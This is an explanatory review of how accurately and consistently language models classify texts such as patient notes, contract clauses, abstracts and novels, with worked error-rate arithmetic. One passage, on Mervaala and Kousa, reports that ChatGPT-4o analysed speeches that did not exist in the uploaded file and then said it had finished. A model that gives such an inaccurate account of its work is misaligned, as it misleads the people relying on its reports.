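A clinical trial accepts only patients who meet a list of criteria, which staff usually check by reading medical notes. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a 2026 review, describes an early system, RECTIFIER, that Unlu and colleagues tested for a heart failure trial. RECTIFIER searches a patient's notes for relevant passages and uses a language model to answer questions about them. Its accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 100% across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. RECTIFIER was right 97.9% of the time about whether a patient had symptomatic heart failure, and the staff were right 91.7% of the time.

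For heart failure, the review also reports an MCC of 0.924 for RECTIFIER and 0.721 for the staff. An accuracy of 97.9% and an MCC of 0.924 together imply that about five patients in six had the same reference answer. A program that always gave that answer would have been right about 84% of the time. RECTIFIER did far better than that, and the staff did moderately better.

A system that checks criteria one at a time and rejects a patient on any "no" will tend to reject eligible patients, because small error rates on single criteria can add up. Suppose a patient meets all 13 criteria and a model is right about each one 99% of the time, with independent errors. The patient then passes all 13 only 88% of the time. Wrongly accepting an ineligible patient is much less likely, because a model that is wrong about one failed criterion may still be right about another.

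False negatives are the more serious mistakes in trial recruitment, because nobody offers the patient a place and usually nobody finds out. A false positive only takes staff the time to check one record, as long as they confirm eligibility before anyone joins the trial. The accuracy figures for RECTIFIER do not show which kind of mistake was more common.

Some other tests use easier material. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, which introduced the TrialGPT system, used two public datasets with a total of 125 synthetic patients, each described in a short text like an admission note. A good score on such cases is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a real record in which the relevant fact is in one of several hundred notes.

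### Finding clauses in contracts

Lawyers reviewing a contract often begin with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it lets one party audit the other. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, turned 38 of these questions into tasks. In each task, the model gets a clause from a contract in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, and answers whether the clause belongs to a given category. This is easier than a lawyer's usual job, which also requires finding the clause.

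*ContractEval* (2025) also tests whether models can find the relevant text. For 41 categories of legal risk, 19 models had to find the relevant clause or reply that there was none. The test separately records how often models wrongly reply "no related clause", a false negative termed "laziness" in the paper. Models did worse on rare categories and on long clauses.

*Annotation and Classification of Relevant Clauses in Terms-and-Conditions Contracts* (2024) compares a language model, prompted with a few worked examples, with two smaller Italian-language models trained for the task. One of its tables almost certainly swaps the headings for false positives and false negatives. For four types of clause, it lists 153 false positives and 19 false negatives for the prompted model. If the headings are swapped, the model missed 153 clauses and wrongly flagged 19. Within each type, the true positives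 and the listed false positives add up to the same number for all three models: 29, 50, 115 and 42. Three different models would hardly flag exactly the same number of clauses every time, but the totals make sense if they are the numbers of clauses whose right answer was yes.

On that reading, the prompted model found only 83 of the 236 clauses that were present, a sensitivity of 35%. Its specificity was 91% and its precision 81%, with a clause present in 54% of cases. One of the trained Italian models found 207 of the 236 with about the same specificity. The prompted model was usually right when it said that a clause was present, but its "no" was very unreliable.

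A comparison with lawyers is more favourable to the machines. *AGB-DE* (2024) reports that Martin and colleagues had GPT-4 and junior lawyers locate legal issues in contracts, and that GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.74 to the lawyers' 0.667. F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The score does not show whether the model more often missed issues or flagged ones that weren't there. A model would score 0.74 if it found every issue but only 59% of its flags were correct, or if it found only 59% of the issues but raised no false alarms. The first model could be very useful to a lawyer, who can dismiss a wrongly flagged clause in a minute, but the second would miss about two issues in five, leaving the client to discover them later. The little evidence available suggests that models searching contracts miss too many issues, though these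 tests predate the models of 2026.

### Labelling texts in social science

A political scientist who wants to know how many of 50,000 speeches attack immigrants may have only a few assistants to read and label them. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) summarises studies in which GPT-4 matched or beat crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, at this kind of labelling. It also cites Ollion and colleagues' warning that performance varies considerably between tasks.

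Comparisons between a person and a model can mislead if the two did not read the same texts. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) tested models on a general text-labelling task, judging labels that another program had assigned. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was right 87% of the time and a human annotator 80%. The model correctly answered yes in 97% of the true "yes" cases (sensitivity) but correctly answered no in only 46% of the true "no" cases (specificity). The human scored 78% and 83%, respectively.

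Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate (the share of cases where the correct answer is "yes"), so the base rate can be calculated from the other three figures. It was about 80% for Llama and 60% for the human, and a higher base rate favours a model that leans towards "yes". At the human's base rate, Llama would have been right about 77% of the time, less often than the human.

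A social scientist can often tolerate individual errors, because the result of interest is a total or a comparison. False positives and false negatives cancel out in a total if there are equally many of each, but this rarely happens by itself. If 20% of speeches attack immigrants and both sensitivity and specificity are 90%, the model will correctly label 18% of speeches as attacks and wrongly label another 8%, so it will report 26%. Comparisons can also be wrong. If two parties each attack immigrants in 20% of speeches and sensitivity is 90% for both, but specificity is 95% for one and 85% for the other, perhaps because the second discusses immigration more, the model will report 22% and 30%. The researcher may then publish a difference that does not exist. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs* cites work by Egami and colleagues showing that analysts who ignore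 labelling errors can get substantially biased estimates and misleading confidence intervals.

Researchers could use a model's stated confidence to decide which of its answers to check. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) warns that if this confidence is wrong, researchers will accept the labels that most need a human check. Godhwani and Benrimoh asked their models for a confidence between 0 and 1 with every screening decision, then measured the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. Measured against the reviewers' decisions on abstracts, GPT-5's gap was 8 percentage points in the first review and 6 in the second, while GPT-4o mini's was 51 and 68. Measured against final inclusion in the review, even GPT-5's gap was 40 points or more.

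### Why the results range from near-perfect to poor

Huotala and colleagues survey other recent tests of abstract screening, and the results vary widely. In a 2026 test by Qiu and colleagues, the models identified every eligible study and correctly rejected 86% to 93% of the ineligible ones. In a test by Behrouzian and colleagues on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews, GPT-5.1 identified between 32% and 72% of the eligible studies. In a 2025 test by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues of 18 models on three reviews, the share of papers classified correctly was 92% for one review, 88% for another and 40% for the third.

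Accuracy probably depends partly on how explicit the criterion is. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching* used records from a 2018 competition with 13 criteria for patients. One criterion is whether a blood sugar measure called HbA1c is outside the range from 6.5% to 9.5%, which a reader can check by finding the number. Another is whether the patient has advanced cardiovascular disease, which requires deciding what counts as advanced. Unclear criteria are also a problem in abstract screening. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), which classified model errors from six studies, warns against giving a model the reviewers' criteria without improving them first. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs* cites a similar finding by Halterman and Keith that models' labels are more accurate with a detailed codebook, the manual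 that human labellers use.

But clearer criteria may not help much. When Huotala and colleagues refined the criteria in their software engineering reviews, sensitivity rose only slightly. Some criteria concern facts that a title and abstract don't contain, so rewording those criteria can't help.

*ContractEval* found that models did worse on rare clauses, but this may be partly because F1, like precision, falls when yes cases are rare. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity on every category would still get a lower F1 on the rare ones.

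Specificity also depends on the texts, because some "no" cases are much easier than others. Before Figalová and colleagues began testing, the lead reviewer removed 4,160 records whose titles were plainly irrelevant. GPT-5.4's specificity was about 72% on the harder records that remained. If the removed records had stayed in and GPT-5.4 had rejected them all, its specificity would have been about 95% with the same mistakes. This may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and both otto-SR and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose specificities of 98% were measured on much larger searches.

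Questions that divide human readers also tend to be harder for models. In the test by Sanghera and colleagues, the median agreement between human screeners (kappa) was 0.83, but individual reviews ranged from 1 to slightly below zero. Models tended to do worse on the reviews where people did worse, but the link was weak. Model scores accounted for at most 30% of the variation in human scores, and only about 20% for sensitivity.

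A model might also do well because the answers were in its training data. The Cochrane reviews came out in 2023, and the versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Sanghera and colleagues used date from May and June 2024, so the models could have been trained on the published lists of included studies. The best safeguard is to use reviews published after training ended, as *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* did with open Llama and Mistral models. Across 515 prompts and four reviews, the average sensitivity was 84%, the specificity 37% and the precision 18.5%. These results are poor, but they average over many weak prompts, so we can infer little from them about how much memory helps stronger models.

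Other tests suggest that memory is not the main reason for good scores. GPT-5 did far better on Godhwani and Benrimoh's first review, which had only just become a preprint, than on their second, which was already in print. If it had been recalling published lists, it should have done better on the second. GPT-5.4 also did about as well as people on the review by Figalová and colleagues, who searched the databases only in February 2026.

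### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these figures treat the human answer as correct, so they count every disagreement as an error by the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that the human may be wrong instead, or the text and the rule may allow both answers.

If a single reader who misses 13% of eligible studies sets the reference answers, a chatbot that makes no mistakes will appear to have a precision of 87%, because the missed studies count as its false positives. The same problem inflates the measured accuracy of the people who set the reference. Sanghera and colleagues note that the Cochrane authors have a sensitivity of 100% only because their own decisions define which studies were eligible.

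The otto-SR paper reports signs of such errors in published reviews. When its developers repeated 12 Cochrane reviews, the system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, and two people checked every discrepancy. If the original lists had been the reference, up to 50 correct answers would have counted as false positives. The original reviewers may not have missed all 50, because the developers were also updating the reviews and some of the extra studies may have appeared after the first searches. With the added studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and a third lost one.

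Sometimes a model's answers can reasonably be scored against either of two references. In Godhwani and Benrimoh's second review, GPT-5 flagged 225 abstracts. The human reviewers had passed 659 abstracts on to full-text reading and finally included 71 studies. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 21% and a precision of 61% against the 659 abstracts, and 52% and 16% against the 71 studies. The first comparison measures how closely GPT-5's screening matches the reviewers' screening, and the second measures how well it finds the studies they finally included. The second matters more to a review, but it also counts GPT-5 as wrong when the deciding facts appear only in the full text.

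Some texts have no reference answer. Figalová and colleagues could confirm eligibility only for records that somebody had passed to the next stage and whose full text they could obtain. Another 209 records did not reach that stage, and 63 full texts were unavailable. The count of 316 eligible studies omits any eligible ones among these, so the true sensitivity of both people and models is probably lower than 82%.

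Agreement among models doesn't show whether the models or the human reviewers are right. The models that Huotala and colleagues tested agreed closely with one another, averaging 0.83 on a chance-corrected measure called Gwet's AC1, but they agreed poorly with the human decisions. The two scores are not directly comparable, because AC1 tends to be high when most answers are "no". Still, the models may all be reading the criteria in a way the reviewers did not intend, or they may all be catching the reviewers' mistakes. Someone would have to reread the abstracts to find out.

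Researchers often reread the cases where model and human differ, and correct the reference where the human was wrong. This is fairer to the model than leaving the errors in, but it can only raise the model's score. When both gave the same wrong answer, the case isn't reread, and the model's answer still counts as correct.

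## Does the length of the text matter?

Most of the tests above used short texts, such as an abstract or a contract clause. A novel is hundreds of times longer than an abstract. A chatbot can confirm that a novel contains a sex act from a single page, but it has to check the whole book before it can rule one out.

If a model overlooks half of every text and answers "no" whenever it has found nothing, the overlooked pages will never cause a false positive, but it will miss every book whose only relevant scene is on those pages. Incomplete reading therefore mostly produces false negatives. (The asymmetry reverses for a question such as "Is every invoice dated?", where one undated invoice proves a "no".)

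One can tell a model not to answer "no" just because a text doesn't mention something. *ClueWeaver* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long stories from selected passages, and one of its prompts includes the rule that "only explicit contradiction" eliminates an option. This works for multiple-choice questions about a plot, but it can't work for "Does this book contain a sex act?", because books without one don't contain a sentence saying so.

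### Finding one passage in a long text

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even *War and Peace* fits in the context window of GPT 5.6 Sol. But a model can still fail to use the relevant sentence when the whole text is in its prompt.

The usual test of how well models handle long texts is called needle in a haystack. A researcher inserts one sentence into a long, unrelated text and asks the model about that sentence. Leading models score almost perfectly, which, according to *SCOUT* (2026), creates an illusion that long texts are no longer a problem. The test is easy partly because the question tends to repeat words from the inserted sentence. Language models relate the parts of a text through a mechanism called attention, which is very good at matching repeated words.

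Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed that help in *NOLIMA*. In one of their inserted sentences, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model can answer only if it connects the opera house with the city. Some questions need a second step, such as which character has been to Saxony, the state that Dresden is in. The researchers wrote 58 such question-sentence pairs, placed each sentence at 26 positions in texts made of book snippets, and tested 12 models at lengths from 250 to 32,000 tokens.

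All 12 models did much worse on longer texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% on the shortest texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, which is about a quarter the length of a typical novel. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3% to 42.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.6% to 29.8%. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 models scored less than half of what they had on short texts.

Many real questions resemble this test more than the original one. A novelist is unlikely to use the words "sex act" in a sex scene, and a nurse may record a drug that implies a diagnosis without naming the diagnosis.

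Some newer models do much better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted the NoLiMa questions for texts of up to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens. GPT-5 answered every one-step question correctly at every length, and 15 of 16 two-step questions at the longest. Gemini 3 Flash also answered every one-step question correctly, while its two-step scores varied between 56% and 94% with no clear relation to length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one-step questions still fell from 100% at 10,000 characters to 56% at 700,000.

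These scores probably overstate the newer models' reliability, because the 2026 questions seem to be easier than the originals. Banerjee and colleagues used only two groups of questions, both about what a character can't eat or drink. GPT-4o answered 14 of 16 two-step questions correctly at 500,000 characters, but in the original test it had fallen below 70% on a text about a quarter as long. With only 16 cases at each length, each additional mistake also lowers a score by about six percentage points.

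Small models that an office can run on its own computers remain weak. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on the NoLiMa benchmark at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. The paper's change to how the model handles positions in the text raised these scores substantially, to 56.5% and 29.1%.

Every NoLiMa question has an answer in the text, so the scores show how often models miss information but not how often they report information the text doesn't contain.

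### Judging claims about whole novels

A test called NoCha measures both kinds of error. To build it, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (*One Thousand and One Pairs*, 2024) asked people who had read recent novels to write pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. For Robert Jackson's *Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character named Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit only if it labels both claims in the pair correctly.

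A model that calls every claim true would get about half of the single claims right but none of the pairs, because it would mislabel the false claim in each pair. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. If a model correctly labels a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones, and its mistakes on the two are independent, it will get *a* × *b* of the pairs right.

GPT-4o did best, getting both claims right in 55.8% of the pairs it could be tested on. It labelled 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, so it would have got 59% of the pairs if its mistakes on the two claims were independent. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.0%. Opus was better on true claims (82% correct) than false ones (65%), while Sonnet was better on false claims (84%) than true ones (55%). The five open models all scored below the 25% expected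 from guessing. Gemma-10M, an open model tested with a simplified prompt, labelled 78% of true claims and 19% of false ones correctly, and got 7.5% of the pairs.

People found the task easy. Readers who knew the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree with both labels in about 95% of pairs. All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

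Length was part of the reason for the low scores. Four of the books were short story collections, so Karpinska and colleagues tested the same claims with either the relevant story or the entire collection in the prompt. Claude 3 Opus got up to 44.5 percentage points fewer pairs right with the entire collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT-4 models had smaller drops, and the Gemini models were fairly steady. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also reports that added length lowers accuracy even when a model has retrieved the right information.

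But models also made many mistakes on the single stories, and accuracy depended heavily on how much of the book they needed to check a claim. Across the commercial models, accuracy was 59.8% for pairs that one or two sentences could settle, 47.6% for those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6% for those that needed the whole book. A sentence or two, or a longer passage, is usually enough to answer "Does this book contain a sex act?", while "Is this a book about grief?" requires the whole book.

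A more recent test found no effect of length but many false alarms. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), researchers planted pairs of contradictory statements in long machine-written stories and asked a model to find the contradictions. It found them about as often in longer stories as in shorter ones. But it also reported the type of contradiction being tested in 25% of the control stories, where the inserted statements were consistent, and some kind of error in 79%. Most of those reports were of a shift in style, which was reasonable because the inserted sentences were not part of the original story. The false reports of the tested contradiction are harder to justify, but they came from only about six stories.

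### Giving the model only part of the text

Many tools don't put the whole text in the prompt, because it doesn't fit or because long prompts are slow and expensive. The simplest alternative is truncation, which means keeping only the beginning. The Veterans Affairs tool, for example, kept the first 10,000 characters of each contract. If a novel has one relevant scene that is equally likely to be anywhere, a tool that keeps the first 2% of the book can find that scene at most 2% of the time. Its specificity may still be excellent, because it has so little text in which to find a false match. Truncation does less harm when documents put the important facts first.

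A chatbot that lacks part of a text may also make up the missing part. In *Out of Context!*, Mervaala and Kousa gave ChatGPT-4o an 18-page file of 40 numbered speeches and tweets and asked for keywords from each. The first nine results were sound. For text 10, ChatGPT went back to text 3, and from text 16 on it analysed speeches that did not exist. It then said it had finished and offered a summary. The researchers attribute these errors to the context window. But they estimate that the window held about 50 pages, so it seems more likely that the ChatGPT service passed only parts of the file to the model.

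Retrieval is a less crude way to shorten the text. Some chat products use it to search long uploads for relevant passages. Some systems score each passage by the words it shares with the question. Others convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning, then compare the lists. Karpinska and colleagues tested word matching by giving GPT-4o the 5, 25 or 50 highest-scoring passages, each about 285 words long.

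| Text given to GPT-4o | True claims judged true | False claims judged false | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passages | 33.7% | 90.0% | 28.2% |
| 25 passages | 57.5% | 81.7% | 44.1% |
| 50 passages | 65.7% | 79.6% | 49.7% |
| Whole book | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |

With five passages, GPT-4o rejected two-thirds of the true claims, presumably because the supporting passages were missing. Its 90% on false claims is its highest score in the table mostly because it answered "false" so often. The whole-book row covers fewer novels than the others because some were too long for GPT-4o, but the order is the same on a shared set of claims.

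Retrieval does worse still when a question depends on several facts. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on questions that each required two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. The ten best passages included at least one of the required facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. A single clause may be enough to answer "Does this contract let either party audit the other?", but if a later clause cancels it, a system that retrieves only the first will give a confident wrong answer.

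Retrieval also works poorly when the question and the passage have no words in common. For two-step NoLiMa questions about a text of a million characters, Banerjee and colleagues had to retrieve over 200,000 characters to be sure of including the right sentence, so the model would still have to read over a fifth of the text.

A passage also loses its context when software extracts it from a longer text. A paragraph from the middle of a scientific paper rarely names the paper, so a retrieval system can easily miss it when searching for the answer to a question about "Smith et al." Banerjee and colleagues tested five leading models on questions of this kind. When given retrieved passages, the models wrongly labeled 24% to 40% of the answerable questions as unanswerable, compared with 13% to 18% when given the full papers. If the prompt had allowed only yes or no, the models would probably have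 answered "no" in many of these cases.

Adding the paper's title to each passage before the search helped. The ten best passages then included all the evidence for 61% of questions, up from 43.5%. GPT-5's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.61, still below the 0.76 it scored with the full papers.

Another possible remedy is to make the model cite the lines it bases its answer on. On NoLiMa-style texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, this raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points. It made little difference to GPT-5, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on two-step questions at 200,000 characters from 88% to 44%. Citations also let a person check a "yes" quickly by reading the cited line, but they don't help with checking a "no", which has no line to cite.

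Newer systems let the model do its own searching. Belcak and colleagues stored each long text as a file and gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol commands for searching it and opening parts of it. On seven sets of long-text questions, the models scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when they received the whole text. Some of the largest gains probably came from texts too long for Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window.

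This is the most promising result for questions about long documents, but it should reassure people more about "yes" answers than "no" answers. The total amount that Claude Opus 4.5 processed hardly grew as the documents got longer, so it left most of the text in the longest ones unread. That is efficient when the text contains the answer and the model can stop once it finds it, as in most of these tests. But when the true answer is "no", there is nothing to find, and a model that stops early is guessing about the text it hasn't read.

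### Asking about every passage

The remaining workaround covers the whole text by splitting it into passages, often called chunks. Software asks the model the same question about each chunk and flags the text if any answer is "yes". The model therefore only deals with short texts, which it handles best. Modarressi and colleagues used this method when they prepared their test, to check that the books they used as filler contained no accidental answers. They ran Llama 3.3 70B over chunks of 1,000 characters, each overlapping the next by 200 so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk would appear in the next. In a control with planted answers, the model found 99.8% of them. The same model scored 42.7% on such questions at 32,000 tokens, although there it didn't have the worked examples it was given for the chunks.

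The trouble is that every chunk is another chance for a false positive. If *f* is the chance of a false "yes" on one chunk and *n* is the number of chunks, the chance that a clean book gets at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A 100,000-word novel makes 100 chunks of 1,000 words. If the model wrongly says "yes" to 1% of clean chunks, which would be an excellent result in most of the tests above, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through a clean novel without a false "yes", so it flags 63% of clean novels. At a false positive rate of 2% per chunk, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved on abstracts, it would flag 87%. To flag only 5% of clean novels, the model could be wrong about only one clean chunk in 2,000.

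Suppose a library of 1,000 books has 50 that contain a sex act, each in a single chunk, and the model recognises such a chunk 80% of the time. It flags about 46 of the 50, a few of them only because of a false "yes" elsewhere in the book. It also flags about 600 of the 950 books without one, so its precision is 7%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a false "yes" on one chunk of a book doesn't make a false "yes" on another more likely. In practice, errors probably cluster. A model that mistakes childbirth for a sex act will do so repeatedly in a novel about a midwife, but not in books without childbirth. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the clean books, and the model is wrong about 10% of the chunks in those books, the average error rate is still 1% per chunk, but the model flags only about 10% of clean books. Clustering therefore reduces the number of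 books wrongly flagged but concentrates the mistakes in particular kinds of book. A library that used such a tool might lose few books overall, but these could include most of its novels about midwives.

Requiring more than one "yes" also reduces false positives. If errors were independent, 26% of clean books would get two or more false "yes" answers, and 8% three or more. But this changes the question, since a book with one brief sex scene would usually not be flagged. It also helps little with the midwife novels, where the false answers come in groups.

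Splitting a text also removes context, just as retrieval does. A chunk in which two people wake up together may depend on the previous page for its meaning, and a chunk of a contract may use a term defined elsewhere in the contract. Some questions can't be answered from any single chunk. A plot hole, for example, is a conflict between two places in a story. Detecting one is difficult for models even when the prompt contains the whole of a short story. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

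When one passage can settle the question, chunking is best used to show a person where to look. Modarressi and colleagues did this too, and one of them read every chunk the model had flagged to decide whether it really contained an answer. At a false positive rate of 1%, a novel with no such passage produces one flagged chunk on average, so a reader would check about 1,000 words per book instead of 100,000, plus a page on either side for context. With so little to check, a 63% chance of at least one false flag is tolerable. The reader still won't see any chunk for which the model wrongly answered "no".

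## Does the same question get the same answer twice?

Most of the error rates above come from asking each question once. Figalová and colleagues put their 1,131 records through GPT-5.4 twice, using the same procedure. The totals were close, with 493 records passed on to full-text reading in the first run and 509 in the second, but the answers differed on 94 records, or 8.3%. Of the 316 studies known to be eligible, 29 got through in only one run.

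When two runs give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Two runs that disagree on 8.3% of records must therefore have an average error rate of at least 4.15%. This is why *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats consistent results across repeated trials as a prerequisite for a valid measurement. Consistency isn't enough by itself, because both runs can give the same wrong answer.

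The flip rate is the share of texts for which identical repeated queries do not all return the same answer. It rises with the number of repeats. If a text gets a "yes" with probability p on each run, the chance that k runs do not all agree is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If a chatbot answers "yes" about a text 95% of the time, the chance that its answer flips at least once is 9.5% in two runs, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

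### Chance in the choice of words

The simplest reason the same question can get different answers is a temperature above zero, which makes the program draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 80% and "No" 20%, two runs will disagree 32% of the time, even if the model calculates exactly the same probabilities in both. With a 99% to 1% split, they will disagree about 2% of the time.

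Many users cannot remove this source of chance. The two OpenAI models tested in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) have a default temperature of 1, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini does not support a custom temperature. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, the software requested a temperature of zero on every call. The setting had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models, which returned no error message, so a developer could easily believe that it had worked.

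Reasoning also adds more points where chance can affect the answer. A model that answers in one word makes one random choice, but a reasoning model may make thousands before it reaches the answer. In one run it may mention a detail that it leaves out in another, and so reach a different answer.

In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at temperature zero, gave 65% of the students the same total in all five runs. GPT-5, which needed a temperature of at least 1, did so for only 13%. A total mark adds up many small judgments, so it changes more easily than a single yes or no. The two models also differ in more than temperature, so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

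### Rounding differences at temperature zero

Identical queries often produce different text even at temperature zero, where the output should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

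The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of values to score each token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the scores.

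The order of the additions changes mainly because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, and the size depends on how busy the service is. The score for one user's "Yes" can therefore change slightly because more people are using the chatbot. A common explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a chip 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result each time.

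Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a similar option in SGLang, another program for running models. Organisations that run their own models can use these options, but people using a commercial chatbot can't switch them on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the chips can change the output.

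When a chatbot words its reply to the same question differently, the answer usually stays the same. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, gave Qwen3 4B, a small model, 3,380 questions with known answers at temperature zero. Sending the questions in a different order changed the wording of 29% of the replies, but switched only 1.7% of the answers between right and wrong. With calculations rewritten like those of Thinking Machines Lab, reordering changed none of the replies, and the model ran about 4% slower.

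Rane also tried seven server settings that in theory should not affect the output. On long mathematics problems, they flipped 4.5% to 6.5% of answers. In one word problem from another set, the model inserted an extra word while restating a sentence and then got 13 instead of 26. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with short answers, the same settings flipped at most 0.41% of answers. About 70% of all these flips occurred in the 10% of questions where the model's top two candidate tokens were closest.

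Small rounding differences should therefore flip a one-word answer at temperature zero only rarely, when "Yes" and "No" are almost tied. Rane tested only one small model, so the exact rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But the mechanism is the same, and a rounding difference has many more chances to change the answer when the model writes a long chain of reasoning first.

### Changes the user can't see

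The model can receive different prompts even when two users type the same question. Chat products can add previous messages, general instructions and facts saved from earlier conversations. An administrator who asks about a nineteenth book in one long conversation also sends the earlier 18 questions and answers. A colleague who types the same words in a new conversation sends a much shorter prompt.

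Hidden features can also make a chatbot look more consistent than it is. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, chose open models because commercial services may use caching and retrieval without disclosing it. If a service answered a repeated question from a cache of stored results, ten identical replies would be evidence of only one run.

The model may change between queries. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, warn that they cannot guarantee others will be able to reproduce their results, because companies keep developing these models privately. To reduce this risk, they specified dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A chat window may show only a product name, which can stay the same when the company replaces the model.

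A provider can also change how it runs the same model, for example by storing intermediate results with fewer digits to cut costs. When Rane did this, 3.4% of answers flipped, about twice as many as when the requests arrived in a different order. Average accuracy moved by only 0.13 percentage points because, compared with one of the original runs, the change corrected 63 answers and spoiled 61. A provider that checked only accuracy would see no problem, but an office that had checked its old answers would now be relying on a slightly different set.

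### How often answers flip

*Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (Reiss, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT, judged whether website texts were news. Reiss used 234 German texts, ten versions of the instructions and two temperatures, and repeated each combination ten times, for 46,800 queries in all. He measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.8.

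At a temperature of 0.25, repeats of the same query had an alpha above 0.9. At a temperature of 1, alpha reached an acceptable 0.85 only when Reiss took the majority answer from each group of five. Changing a single word in the instructions caused more disagreement than repeating the query. Reiss did not compare the answers with human labels, so the results measure the model's consistency, not its accuracy. He also tried some of the least consistent prompts on GPT-4, which was much more consistent but still not perfectly so.

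Larger models have generally been more consistent on multiple-choice questions. Pinhanez and colleagues asked each question in a general knowledge test ten times and counted the model as consistent if it chose the same option at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
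| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Lowering the temperature made Llama 3 8B much more consistent but not much more accurate. When the temperature was cut from 1 to 0.3, the model's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.5%, while the share of questions it consistently got wrong rose from 7% to 22%. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) likewise found in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* that raising the temperature reduced consistency without improving performance. Their models, which used expert-written prompts and in some cases extra training on expert-labelled examples, gave highly consistent results when classifying app updates and product reviews.

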